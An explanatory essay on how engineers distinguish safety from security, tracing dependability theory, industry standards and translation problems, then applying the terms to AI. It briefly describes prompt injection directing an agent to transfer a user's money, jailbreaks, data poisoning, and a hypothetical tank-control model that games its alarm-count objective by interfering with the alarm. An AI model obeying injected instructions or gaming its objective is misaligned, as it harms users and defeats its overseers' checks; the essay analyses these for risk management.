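# The engineering distinction between safety and security applied to AI risk

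## Basic concepts: faults, hazards, threats and attackers

Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend to do damage. A railway signal that turns red when its power fails is a safety measure, and the lock on the signal box is a security measure. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) need both, because an AI system can do harm through its own defects, and people can attack it or use it to harm others. A sufficiently capable system might also act against the people who run it, which does not fit neatly into either category.

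*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. Alice sends Bob a message *m*, and noise may flip some of its bits. To help Bob detect such errors, she also sends a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. The paper uses the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) as its example. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with the one that arrived. With a 32-bit checksum, he will fail to detect a thoroughly scrambled message about once in 4.3 billion times.

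Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, also knows how to compute the checksum. She replaces the message with her own, computes its checksum and sends both, so Bob's comparison always succeeds. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, lists this attack as checksum spoofing.

Encrypting a message together with its checksum does not always prevent an attacker from altering it undetected. WEP, an early encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, encrypted both by combining each packet with a secret stream of bits using XOR (written ⊕), which flips a bit wherever the other input is 1. Flipping a bit of the encrypted packet therefore flipped the same bit of the decrypted one. WEP's checksum, a CRC, also obeys the rule CRC(*m* ⊕ *d*) = CRC(*m*) ⊕ CRC(*d*), apart from a constant that an attacker can compute. To change the message by a pattern *d*, an attacker could XOR *d* into the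 message part of the packet and CRC(*d*), adjusted for the constant, into the checksum part. The receiver would then decrypt an altered message with a matching checksum and accept it, although the attacker knew neither the key nor the original text.

A message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), stops Eve because it depends on a secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold. She can read the message and its code, but without *k* she cannot work out the right code for an altered message. The MAC also detects noise, but it does not fully replace safety tools. Bob learns from a failed MAC only that something went wrong, whereas an error-correcting code, a more elaborate relative of the checksum, lets him repair the message. The MAC also no longer stops Eve once she steals *k*, a failure that noise cannot cause.

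### Harm, hazard, risk and threat

Harm is the injury, loss or damage that safety and security engineers try to prevent. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a tank of high-pressure gas beside a workshop is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. The risk from a hazard depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) assesses the hazard of a language model producing biased text that harms some groups of people and benefits others. It rates the severity as critical, because the bias could physically or mentally injure several people, and the likelihood as occasional, meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Multiplying probability by severity gives an index for ranking hazards. The index is the same for a one-in-a-thousand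 chance of one death and a one-in-100,000 chance of a hundred deaths, though many people would not treat them alike.

A threat is a possible deliberate action by an adversary against an asset, meaning something of value. An adversary is an agent that chooses its actions in response to the defences it meets. Eve, for example, finds out which code Alice uses before attacking her line, whereas noise affects the line in the same way whatever the code. Lin and colleagues count criminal groups, state-sponsored hackers and malicious insiders among the adversaries of an AI system. Khlaaf treats a threat as a type of hazard, which suits engineers who want a single list of everything that could go wrong.

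A vulnerability is a weakness inside a system that allows an external cause to harm it. In Alice's first arrangement, the vulnerability was the public recipe for the checksum. The external cause need not be a person. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) compares an intruder who exploits a software flaw with radiation that disturbs a circuit because somebody left out the shielding.

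### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues wanted one vocabulary for the engineers who study breakdowns and the specialists who study attacks. They define a system as anything that interacts with other things, and its environment as those other things. The boundary is where the system and its environment meet. A system delivers a service to its users, and a failure occurs when that service departs from the system's intended function. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

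A fault lies dormant until something activates it and causes an error. Many errors never reach the system's boundary, because nothing uses the wrong value or a correct value overwrites it in time. When a component fails, its failure is a fault for the larger system that contains it, and the sequence from fault to error to failure can start again there. Other standards order the terms differently, and Khlaaf follows one in which a fault is the manifestation of an error.

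A controller protects the pressure tank by reading a sensor and, when the pressure passes 10 bar, closing a relay that opens a relief valve. Over the years, a contact in the relay corrodes. This is a fault, and it stays dormant while the pressure is low because the controller never uses the relay. When the pressure passes 10 bar, the controller sends its command, but the corroded contact carries no current and the valve stays shut. The controller now records the valve as open, and this incorrect state is an error. Because the gas does not escape, the controller has failed to deliver its service, and this failure is a new fault for the plant around it. The tank bursts unless the plant has a second relief valve that opens.

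Suppose instead that the relay works, but the programmer who wrote the controller's network software forgot to check the length of incoming messages. This flaw is a vulnerability, even though the programmer meant no harm. An intruder sends an overlong message that overwrites the stored limit, changing it from 10 bar to 100. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the attack is a malicious external fault, and the false limit is the error it causes. The error goes unnoticed until the pressure passes 10 bar. The controller then compares the reading with 100 and does nothing, so the valve stays shut and the tank bursts as before.

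From the error onwards the two cases are nearly the same, and a stronger tank or a wall around it would protect the workers in both. They differ in what leads to the error. The corroded contact fails whenever the pressure happens to rise, and its corrosion does not depend on the state of the second valve. The intruder can wait for the week when the second valve is out for repair, or change the limit in both controllers if they run the same software. Replacing the relay solves the problem until the new one wears out, but an intruder shut out by a corrected program may look for another flaw.

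Security practitioners usually divide what an attacker can damage into three properties. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to a system or its data. Availability is readiness to deliver the correct service. Eve breaks confidentiality by reading the message, integrity by changing it and availability by cutting the line; the MAC protects only integrity. The intruder at the tank destroyed the integrity of the stored limit and, through it, the availability of the relief valve. The corroded contact made the valve unavailable with no intruder present. Because such failures can happen without an attacker, Avižienis and colleagues list integrity and availability under both security and dependability, their general term for service that deserves trust. They list confidentiality only under security, and safety,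 which they define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, only under dependability.

### Terms for AI systems

The same vocabulary applies to AI, with a few additions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes an AI model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or text generation. Most current models learn from data. Training runs through many examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Anyone who copies them has the model, so the weights are an obvious asset to steal. Models whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download are called open-weight models.

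An engineer can find a corroded relay in a machine and remove it. A trained model that gives a dangerous answer often contains no single faulty part because, as Khlaaf puts it, its design determines only how it learns and not what it learns. The cause may lie in the training examples, the training procedure or millions of weights at once.

An AI system consists of one or more models and other components, such as a user interface or a filter that blocks certain outputs. As with the tank, it matters where we draw the system boundary. The system may block a model's answer to a dangerous question, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

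*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents. With a chatbot, a person reads the output and decides what to do about it, whereas an agent's errors can cross the system boundary as actions before anyone has a chance to notice them.

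Three further words name ways in which such systems come to do harm:

- A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that somebody writes to get past a system's safeguards and obtain harmful output.
- Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It may involve a jailbreak but often needs none: a swindler who asks for a polite business letter has nothing to get past.
- Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals, or acting in ways, that its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, so that the intentions in question may also be those of users or of society as a whole.

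The tank controller can illustrate misalignment. Suppose that a developer wants the tank to stay at low pressure, so they replace the fixed limit with a model and train it to keep the number of pressure alarms low. A model that learned to hold the sensor reading just under the alarm level, or to interfere with the alarm, would score as well as one that kept the pressure low. The failure would come from a specification that poorly represented the developer's aim, not from an attacker, a worn-out component or a mistake in carrying out the training.

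### Two criteria for telling safety from security

People distinguish safety from security by one of two rules, and often by both at once without noticing. One is the intent criterion, under which safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns intended harm. Lin and colleagues follow this rule when they define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harmful outcomes, and secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Harm counts as intended only if someone meant to cause the harm itself, not just to perform the act that led to it. Karanikas (2018) points out in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* that operators often do something on purpose that proves wrong in hindsight. If a worker deliberately silences the tank's alarm to keep production running and the tank then bursts, the burst is still an accident.

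Khlaaf uses the direction criterion, defining safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from its environment. The distinction depends only on which side of the system's boundary the harm comes from and which side it affects, not on anyone's state of mind.

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) uses the two distinctions in its name, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. It compares how the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications industries use the words "safety" and "security", and finds inconsistencies and overlaps. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of case.

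| | Harm runs from the system outward | Harm runs from the environment inward |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody intends the harm** | A corroded relay keeps the valve shut and the tank bursts. Both criteria: safety. | A tsunami floods a nuclear plant, as at Fukushima in 2011. Intent: safety. Direction: security. |
| **Somebody intends the harm** | A person obtains instructions for a poison from an undamaged chatbot. Intent: security. Direction: safety. | An intruder rewrites the pressure limit. Both criteria: security. |

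The chatbot in the table is the hardest case to classify in AI. If the person simply asked and the system complied, the intent criterion makes this a security matter, because he intends to hurt someone. But he has not altered the chatbot, copied its weights, read anything confidential or disrupted its operation. The harm runs outward, to whoever drinks the poison, so the direction criterion makes it a safety matter. Lin and colleagues place deliberate misuse under security, while Bengio and colleagues count it under safety and reserve "security" for resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks. If the person needs a jailbreak, the case is even harder to classify, because he must first get past the system's safeguards before the harm can run outward.

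The case of the hacked tank controller also has two parts. Under the direction criterion, keeping the intruder out of the controller is security, and keeping the tank from killing the workers is safety. Under the intent criterion, the whole event belongs to security.

The direction criterion's answer also depends on where one draws the system boundary. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 crashed the aircraft on purpose. If the system includes the crew, the cause was internal, which points to safety, but if the system is only the aircraft, the co-pilot attacked it from outside, which points to security. The intent criterion points to security wherever the boundary is, because he acted deliberately, and Karanikas finds it strange that the crash was investigated as a safety event.

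## How engineers came to separate safety from security

Safety and security were separate occupations long before anyone wrote down a criterion to distinguish them. In *Safety and security in and through practice*, a thesis on nuclear research and emergency management in Belgium, Glesner traces the word "security" to the formation of nation states, when it meant the state's survival under the threat of war. Until a few decades ago, most people saw security as a job for armies and police. Safety specialists, meanwhile, studied dangerous plants and the organisations that ran them. The two groups wrote separate literatures and borrowed little from each other until the turn of the century.

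Separating safety from security did little harm while machines were hard to reach. As Kriaa (2016) describes, industrial control systems used to consist of mechanical and electrical devices with proprietary standards, and the people who analysed their safety considered only accidental component failures and software errors. Anyone who wanted to burst a plant's pressure tank had to get onto the site first. Operators then moved to off-the-shelf software, internet protocols and remote access, partly to save money, which allowed attacks from a distance.

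Computer scientists felt the need for a common vocabulary earlier, because their machines both broke down and attracted intruders.

### Dependability theory takes in the attacker

In 1980 two professional bodies for fault-tolerant computing, the design of computers that keep working when parts of them fail, set up a joint committee to settle the field's terms. Researchers presented seven position papers in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie, a computer scientist in Toulouse, published a synthesis in 1985. The faults they classified were accidental, such as a part wearing out, a cosmic ray disturbing a memory chip, or a designer making a mistake.

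Laprie's book *Dependability: Basic Concepts and Terminology* followed in 1992. According to Avižienis and colleagues, Laprie among them, its two principal innovations were making security an attribute of dependability and adding intentional, malicious faults to the classes of fault.

Attacks thus became another cause of errors, and the field's four methods applied to them. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, fault tolerance keeps the service going despite them, fault removal finds and repairs them, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they will lead to. At the tank, using a relay with better contacts is fault prevention, and adding a second relief valve is fault tolerance. A programmer who corrects the unchecked message length is removing a fault, whether or not an intruder found it first. Forecasting carried over least well, and in 2004 "Basic Concepts and Taxonomy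 of Dependable and Secure Computing" acknowledged that no consensus had yet emerged on how to measure dependability and security.

Security specialists, who had concentrated on keeping secrets, also came to give integrity and availability the attention that their own definitions had always called for. Avižienis and colleagues present this as two communities converging by different routes. The convergence was mostly on dependability's terms, however, and they acknowledge giving confidentiality less space than it deserves.

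### Thirty-one kinds of fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. Here are the values for three faults from the pressure-tank example.

| Viewpoint | Corroded relay contact | Programmer's missing length check | Intruder's overlong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase: development or use | use | development | use |
| Boundary: internal or external | internal | internal | external |
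| Cause: natural or human-made | natural | human-made | human-made |
| Dimension: hardware or software | hardware | software | software |
| Objective: malicious or not | does not apply | not malicious | malicious |
| Intent: deliberate or not | does not apply | not deliberate | does not apply |
| Capability: accident or incompetence | does not apply | depends on the programmer | does not apply |
| Persistence: permanent or transient | permanent | permanent | transient |

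Eight viewpoints with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which the four co-authors judge 31 likely. Natural faults show how the others are ruled out. Half of the combinations, 128, have a natural cause. Nature has no objective, intent or competence, so only four other viewpoints can vary, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Natural faults are physical and therefore affect hardware, which leaves 8. An external cause can act only once the system is in use, which rules out 2 more, and a production defect stays in the part that has it, so it can't be transient, which rules out 1. That leaves 5: the permanent production defect, and internal decay or outside interference during use, each permanent or transient.

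Malicious faults fill 6 of the 31 classes, and mistakes and bad decisions by people who meant no harm fill another 20. Well-meaning people are therefore the most varied source of faults, but not necessarily the most frequent, because the count doesn't measure how often each kind occurs.

Objective, intent and capability all concern the person behind a human-made fault. The objective is malicious if that person wanted to harm the system during its use. This is close to the intent criterion, but Avižienis and colleagues use "intent" more narrowly, for whether the person meant to perform the act. Someone who forgets a length check makes a mistake, an act they did not intend and are unaware of. The worker who silenced the tank's alarm made a bad decision, a deliberate act without malice. Designers often make such decisions to save money or to keep a system fast and easy to use, and often nobody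 recognises the fault until the system has failed.

The capability viewpoint was new in 2004. Avižienis and colleagues point out that some very harmful mistakes made without malice, which most engineers would call accidents, come from people who lack the competence for the job they have taken on. A whole organisation can lack it too. Their example is the AAS, a system meant to replace America's ageing air traffic control, whose failed development wasted $1.5 billion. The original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, which the new contract of 1994 raised to five minutes. A board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a disaster came from accident or incompetence.

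The co-authors ask neither question about malicious faults. They divide them into malicious logic, such as Trojan horses, viruses and worms, and intrusion attempts, which need not involve any software. Examples of intrusion attempts include heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer, so that the resulting errors let someone past its protections, and an administrator exceeding his rights. An insider's attack still counts as an external fault because the system's environment includes its administrators and users, which will seem odd to people who think of insiders as part of the system. The co-authors also mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its operators without anyone having meant it to, as an example of the unexpected challenges that growing complexity may bring.

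### One attribute against three

Avižienis and colleagues treat safety as a single attribute because they define it only by the end of the chain from fault to failure. A failure counts against safety only if it is catastrophic, meaning that its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service. The cause does not matter, so a tank that bursts because of a corroded relay and one that bursts because of an intruder are both safety failures. Glesner quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as saying that blowing up a chemical plant is equally harmful whether somebody does it on purpose or by accident.

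Security has no single bad outcome of this kind. A computer that refuses every request keeps its secrets but is useless, while one that lets anybody change its files is available but untrustworthy. Avižienis and colleagues therefore require confidentiality, integrity and availability together, and define each in terms of permission. Confidentiality already depended on authorisation. Integrity now excludes only unauthorised alterations, and availability counts only for authorised actions. Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, place the words "authorized actions" beside the link between security and the three attributes it shares with dependability.

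Safety therefore depends on whether people are harmed, and security on whether actions are authorised. An intruder who reads the tank's pressure log breaches security without endangering anyone, while an authorised operator who misreads the gauge may kill his colleagues without breaching security. The two overlap when an unauthorised act leads to a catastrophe, as with the rewritten pressure limit. One awkward result of this scheme is that a person who simply asks a chatbot for a poison breaches none of the three security properties.

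### Harming, and letting others harm

Burns, McDermid and Dobson published *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* in *The Computer Journal* the same year as Laprie's book. They defined a safety failure as one that harms people directly and a security failure as one that enables others to harm them. A stuck relief valve is a safety failure, whereas a gate lock that no longer catches is a security failure because harm occurs only if someone comes through the gate and causes it.

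Their rule labels each failure separately, so it can be applied to an event that involves several. When the intruder bursts the tank, the network software lets him in, which is a security failure, and the controller then keeps the valve shut, which is a safety failure.

Karanikas reads Burns and his co-authors as sorting events by whether anyone intended the adverse consequences. In most cases the two readings agree, because people who exploit an enabling failure usually mean to do harm. They differ when a lost lorry driver enters through the gate with the broken lock and reverses into the tank. Under the rule of Burns and his co-authors, the lock's failure is a security failure because it enabled somebody else to do harm, but under the intent criterion the event is an accident because nobody intended the harm.

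### A grid for several industries

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet came to the problem from critical infrastructure, where people from several industries have to plan together. On their SEMA grid each industry can mark what it means by the two words. These are its four corners, with examples from a chemical works and its power supply:

- **Accidental, from the system outward.** A cracked pipe at a chemical works releases chlorine over the neighbouring houses. Nearly every industry calls this safety.
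- **Malicious, from the environment inward.** A saboteur fells the pylon that supplies the works. Most industries call this security.
- **Accidental, from the environment inward.** A storm fells the same pylon.
- **Malicious, from the system outward.** Somebody releases the chlorine deliberately, using the plant's own valves.

Confusion is worst over whether storms and deliberate releases are safety or security problems. To a power engineer, a grid's "security" includes its ability to keep working after losing a line, whatever the cause, so spare transmission capacity is a security measure. To a nuclear operator, security means guarding against theft and sabotage. Glesner cites nuclear and electrical security as an example of how "safety" and "security" can swap meanings between fields. If a grid operator warns a nuclear plant that the security of its supply has fallen, the plant's manager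 could mistake a risk of losing power for a threat of sabotage.

Karanikas objects that the line between system and environment leaves out malicious agents within a system, citing the two bodyguards who assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984. He also objects that an accident can start in the environment. The second objection applies to anyone who uses only the two corners with agreed names, but the full grid covers such accidents, including storms. The bodyguards are harder to place. Including them requires either a third direction, from one part of the system to another, or a boundary between them and Gandhi.

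According to Glesner, writers on the subject used both distinctions until a few years ago, but the distinction by malicious intent gradually absorbed the distinction by origin, which brought scholarly usage into line with everyday speech. The older distinction, by origin, survives in places, and Khlaaf's definitions for AI systems are based on it.

### Standards in pairs

By the time scholars had clarified the concepts of safety and security, the two engineering communities had built separate institutions. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, a report from the European research project MERgE, which searched the literature up to early 2015, describes two groups with their own standards, conferences and journals, and very few courses that teach both subjects.

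The standards nevertheless resemble each other. Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander (2017), in *Railway safety and security*, drew the safety terms of ISO Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, as a chain of causes and effects. They did the same for a set of ISO security terms and found the two chains isomorphic, meaning that every link in one has a counterpart in the other. The standards differ in which causes an engineer has to look for.

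IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety equipment, and other industries have derived their own standards from it. It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which is broad enough to include the risk of an attack. Its methods, however, deal with random part failures and design mistakes. Under the 2010 edition, an analyst who finds that malevolent or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable should also analyse the security threat. Other standards cover how to keep attackers out.

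Carmakers use separate standards for safety and cybersecurity. ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO/SAE 21434 defines cybersecurity as a condition in which a vehicle's assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios. Brakes that fail because a chip has overheated fall under ISO 26262. If an attacker disables them by radio, safety engineers still care about the result, but the analysis of how the attacker got in falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

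Aviation also treats safety and security separately. Engineers develop aircraft systems under a 2010 guideline, ARP 4754A, and since 2014 they have had a separate document for "airworthiness security", called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. A companion text, DO-356, defines classes of "threat condition" that correspond to the safety engineers' classes of "failure condition". Certifying an aircraft involves both processes.

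Attacks did much to bring about these pairs. MERgE names the hijackings of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010 that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plants. After 2001, people who studied nuclear accidents had to consider that one of the hijacked aircraft could have hit the reactors at Three Mile Island. Glesner credits the nuclear industry with being first to think about safety and security together, while Kriaa credits aerospace.

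Regulation followed more slowly. When MERgE reported, aviation companies had written security standards, but the corresponding regulation did not yet exist. The project's explanation is that governments long ago handed much of safety regulation to international bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, but treat security as a matter of national sovereignty. If that is right, politics has helped keep safety and security separate, since a state risks far less by sharing an accident report than by sharing a list of its weaknesses.

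### Languages with one word

English has separate words for safety and security, but several other languages use one word for both, including German (*Sicherheit*), Swedish (*säkerhet*), Spanish (*seguridad*), Italian (*sicurezza*), Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*). Dutch speakers in practice use *veiligheid* for both, which TU Delft notes can cause confusion. Engineers writing in these languages have to add another word whenever the difference matters.

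French is more confusing, because the meanings of *sécurité* and *sûreté* swap between fields. The trade magazine Control Global's *Safety and security* lists *sécurité* as the one French word for both safety and security, and Schon (2008), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, regrets the same ambiguity. But the French description of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* uses *sécurité* for safety in hazardous industries and *sûreté* for protection against outside threats. The nuclear industry reverses this usage. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (2009), a report from IRSN, France's institute for nuclear safety, is titled *Approche comparative entre sûreté et sécurité nucléaires* in the original French. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines *sûreté* as protection against malicious acts, except in nuclear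 power. Dependability is *sûreté de fonctionnement*, and Laprie's French-speaking colleagues distinguished *sécurité-innocuité* (harmlessness) from *sécurité-confidentialité*.

The Russian term *yadernaya bezopasnost* can mean either nuclear safety or nuclear security. Two governments negotiating through interpreters could therefore agree to cooperate on it with one expecting reactor inspectors and the other expecting guards and fences. In its Russian texts, the International Atomic Energy Agency calls nuclear security "physical nuclear safety" (*fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost*). In its Chinese texts, it uses *anbao* for security and *anquan* for safety. But the Nuclear Security Summits, which heads of government held between 2010 and 2016 to discuss keeping bomb material from terrorists, used *anquan* in their official Chinese name, *he anquan fenghui*, which could equally mean "nuclear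 safety summit". It is hard to establish whether any agreement went wrong because of this ambiguity.

People can confuse safety and security even when their language has a word for each. Clements and StJohn-Green warn in *Safety Versus Security* that in the English-speaking nuclear industry, too, a culture of "safety first" can hide the difference between an accident and an attack on the plant's computers.

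## Competing definitions of AI safety and AI security

AI researchers inherited the words "safety" and "security" from older fields. Lin and colleagues trace the term "AI safety" to the mid-2000s, when people began to worry about machines more intelligent than humans. It then meant protecting humanity from such a machine, whether the danger came from a flaw in the machine or from an unforeseen situation. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, narrowed the term to accidents in machine learning and treated security as a neighbouring field. Other researchers later counted attacks on AI systems as safety problems, and at least one security specialist counted safety as a branch of security.

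Several groups have since tried to settle the definitions of AI safety and AI security. Much of their disagreement comes from wanting definitions for different purposes, such as advising governments, testing products or allocating research funding.

### Which word covers everything

Governments tend to use "safety" most broadly. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to get a shared account of the evidence. The 2025 edition, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

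The 2026 edition leaves out some topics that its predecessor covered, including bias, privacy and copyright, but still defines safety broadly. It divides risks into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as invented facts and loss of human control; and systemic risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. Within this broad definition, the intent criterion separates malicious use from malfunctions, but systemic risks fit neither category. When a firm replaces its junior writers with a chatbot that works well, for example, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has attacked anything. The broad definition is more useful to a minister who wants to know what might go wrong than to a manager deciding whom to assign to a problem.

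Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, use "safety" almost as broadly in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, but their purpose is to test AI agents before companies deploy them. They define safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, whether caused by accident or attack. Security is the part of safety that protects the system and its assets from adversaries. They extend the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability with authenticity (checking who is acting) and non-repudiation (keeping records that prove who did what).

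Ghosh and colleagues chose this arrangement because agents can turn a small technical weakness into harm to a user. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to transfer money, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, that is a security failure, and the user's lost money is a safety harm. Like the older scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, this one defines safety by the outcome alone. It is hard to apply consistently, though. Ghosh and colleagues first give coordination errors as an example of a safety hazard and not a security one, then list them among security risks, and finally say they will use the two terms interchangeably.

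Cisco formally treats AI safety and AI security as equals. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping AI systems to behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Neither definition mentions harm. The framework lists 19 attackers' objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, with a separate list of 25 kinds of harmful content. It covers safety and security together because one attacker may use prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to extract training data. The report also shortens the framework's name to "AI Security Framework", which makes security the umbrella term, whereas NVIDIA's team chose safety.

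### Two outlooks that risk managers need

A broad definition of "AI safety" can mislead people used to a narrow one. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which academics call for "AI safety" rules intended to cover attacks. Officials who separate safety from security may think the academics mean only accidents, and leave attacks out of the rules.

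Qi and colleagues wrote as Britain and the United States were setting up AI Safety Institutes, both since renamed, and gave examples of safety efforts that left out security. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending against adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work separately. The Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity. In the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of those five referred to attacks on AI.

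Their framework compares the two fields on four points. The first is what each field protects, where the framework follows the direction criterion. The second is each field's threat model, meaning its assumptions about where trouble comes from, and here the framework follows the intent criterion.

Together, the two criteria describe each field's typical problems well but don't determine what to call the mixed cases. Qi and colleagues can accept this ambiguity because they want risk managers to cover both sets of problems whatever the labels, and they acknowledge that safety researchers increasingly have to consider attackers too.

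The third comparison is mathematical. *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the loss when a system with settings *θ* receives an input *x*. Safety engineers can often treat failures as draws from a fairly stable distribution, so they choose *θ* to minimise the average loss, E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], over the inputs they expect in ordinary use. Security engineers have to assume that somebody is choosing *x*, so they choose *θ* to minimise the largest loss any available input could cause, max *L*(*θ*, *x*). If a chatbot reveals a poison recipe in response to one prompt in a million, ten million ordinary prompts would produce about ten leaks, but an attacker who knows the right prompt gets the recipe every time.

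The last comparison covers governance and liability. In aviation, safety officials enforce technical standards and operating procedures, while security officials screen passengers and strengthen cockpit doors. The two jobs need different experts, budgets and partners, and Qi and colleagues expect governments to copy such arrangements when they regulate AI.

### A definition by intent and its gap

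Lin and colleagues want a sharper distinction between AI safety and AI security, based on intent. A safe system must avoid unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain, and a secure one must preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack. They hope this distinction will help funders direct money and regulators match rules to risks, with testing before release for unintended failures and cybersecurity standards for attacks.

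These definitions leave out some intentional misuse. If a swindler gets a chatbot to write a convincing letter to send to pensioners, the harm is intended, so it falls outside the definition of safety. The swindler has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so the harm also falls outside the definition of security. In their summary of chatbot risks, Lin and colleagues put intentional misuse, such as generating disinformation, under security, but avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety.

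Other papers have adopted the distinction based on intent or drawn a similar one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, uses Lin and colleagues' definitions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes safety problems to the model's own "inabilities" and security problems to malicious actors "other than the model itself". This leaves unclear how to classify problems caused by a malicious model. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for audits, closes this gap by putting attacks and harmful misuse in one class and unintentional failures in another, on the grounds that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines.

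Under the intent criterion, the wording of a rule does not settle whether it is a safety or a security requirement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, points out that the label depends on the source of risk. "The agent must not delete files" is a safety requirement if the worry is that the agent will delete them by mistake, and a security requirement if the worry is that an intruder will make it do so, though one line of code may satisfy both.

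### Whether alignment is part of safety

Khlaaf wrote her paper, published in 2023 and posted as a preprint in 2026, mainly for people who assess AI systems. Besides defining safety and security by direction, she objects to treating alignment as safety. Alignment means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that, to a systems engineer, this is a system requirement, a statement of what the people behind the system want it to do. Safety concerns harm to others, including harm caused by the system doing exactly what those people wanted.

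She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car get into the correct lane before a turn. The related safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a lorry to reach its turn meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

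Khlaaf worries that developers will offer evidence that a system follows their intentions as proof that it is safe. In the pressure tank example, an owner who wants as much output as possible might install a model that keeps the pressure as high as it can. The model would be perfectly aligned with the owner but would endanger the workers.

The disagreement depends on whose intentions an aligned system is supposed to follow. If they are the developer's or owner's, Khlaaf is clearly right that an obedient system can be dangerous. But many researchers mean alignment with human values in general, which include not injuring people, and both Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues list alignment among the problems of AI safety. Khlaaf replies that a system with good intentions still needs a risk assessment, because well-meant specifications produce unforeseen harms. This shows that alignment is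 not enough for safety, but it gives less support to her stronger claim that alignment should not count as part of safety at all, since she also counts harm from failures to carry out the intention as a safety problem.

### Six cases under both criteria

Applying the intent and direction criteria to the same cases shows where they differ.

| Case | Intent criterion | Direction criterion |
|---|---|---|
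| A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon | Security | Security for the jailbreak, safety for the weapon's victims |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security |
| A saboteur poisons the training data of a model that diagnoses X-rays | Security | Security for the tampering, safety for the misdiagnosed patients |
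| A hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it | Security | Security for the break-in, safety for the crash |
| A user asks an unprotected model for help with a crime | Security | Safety |

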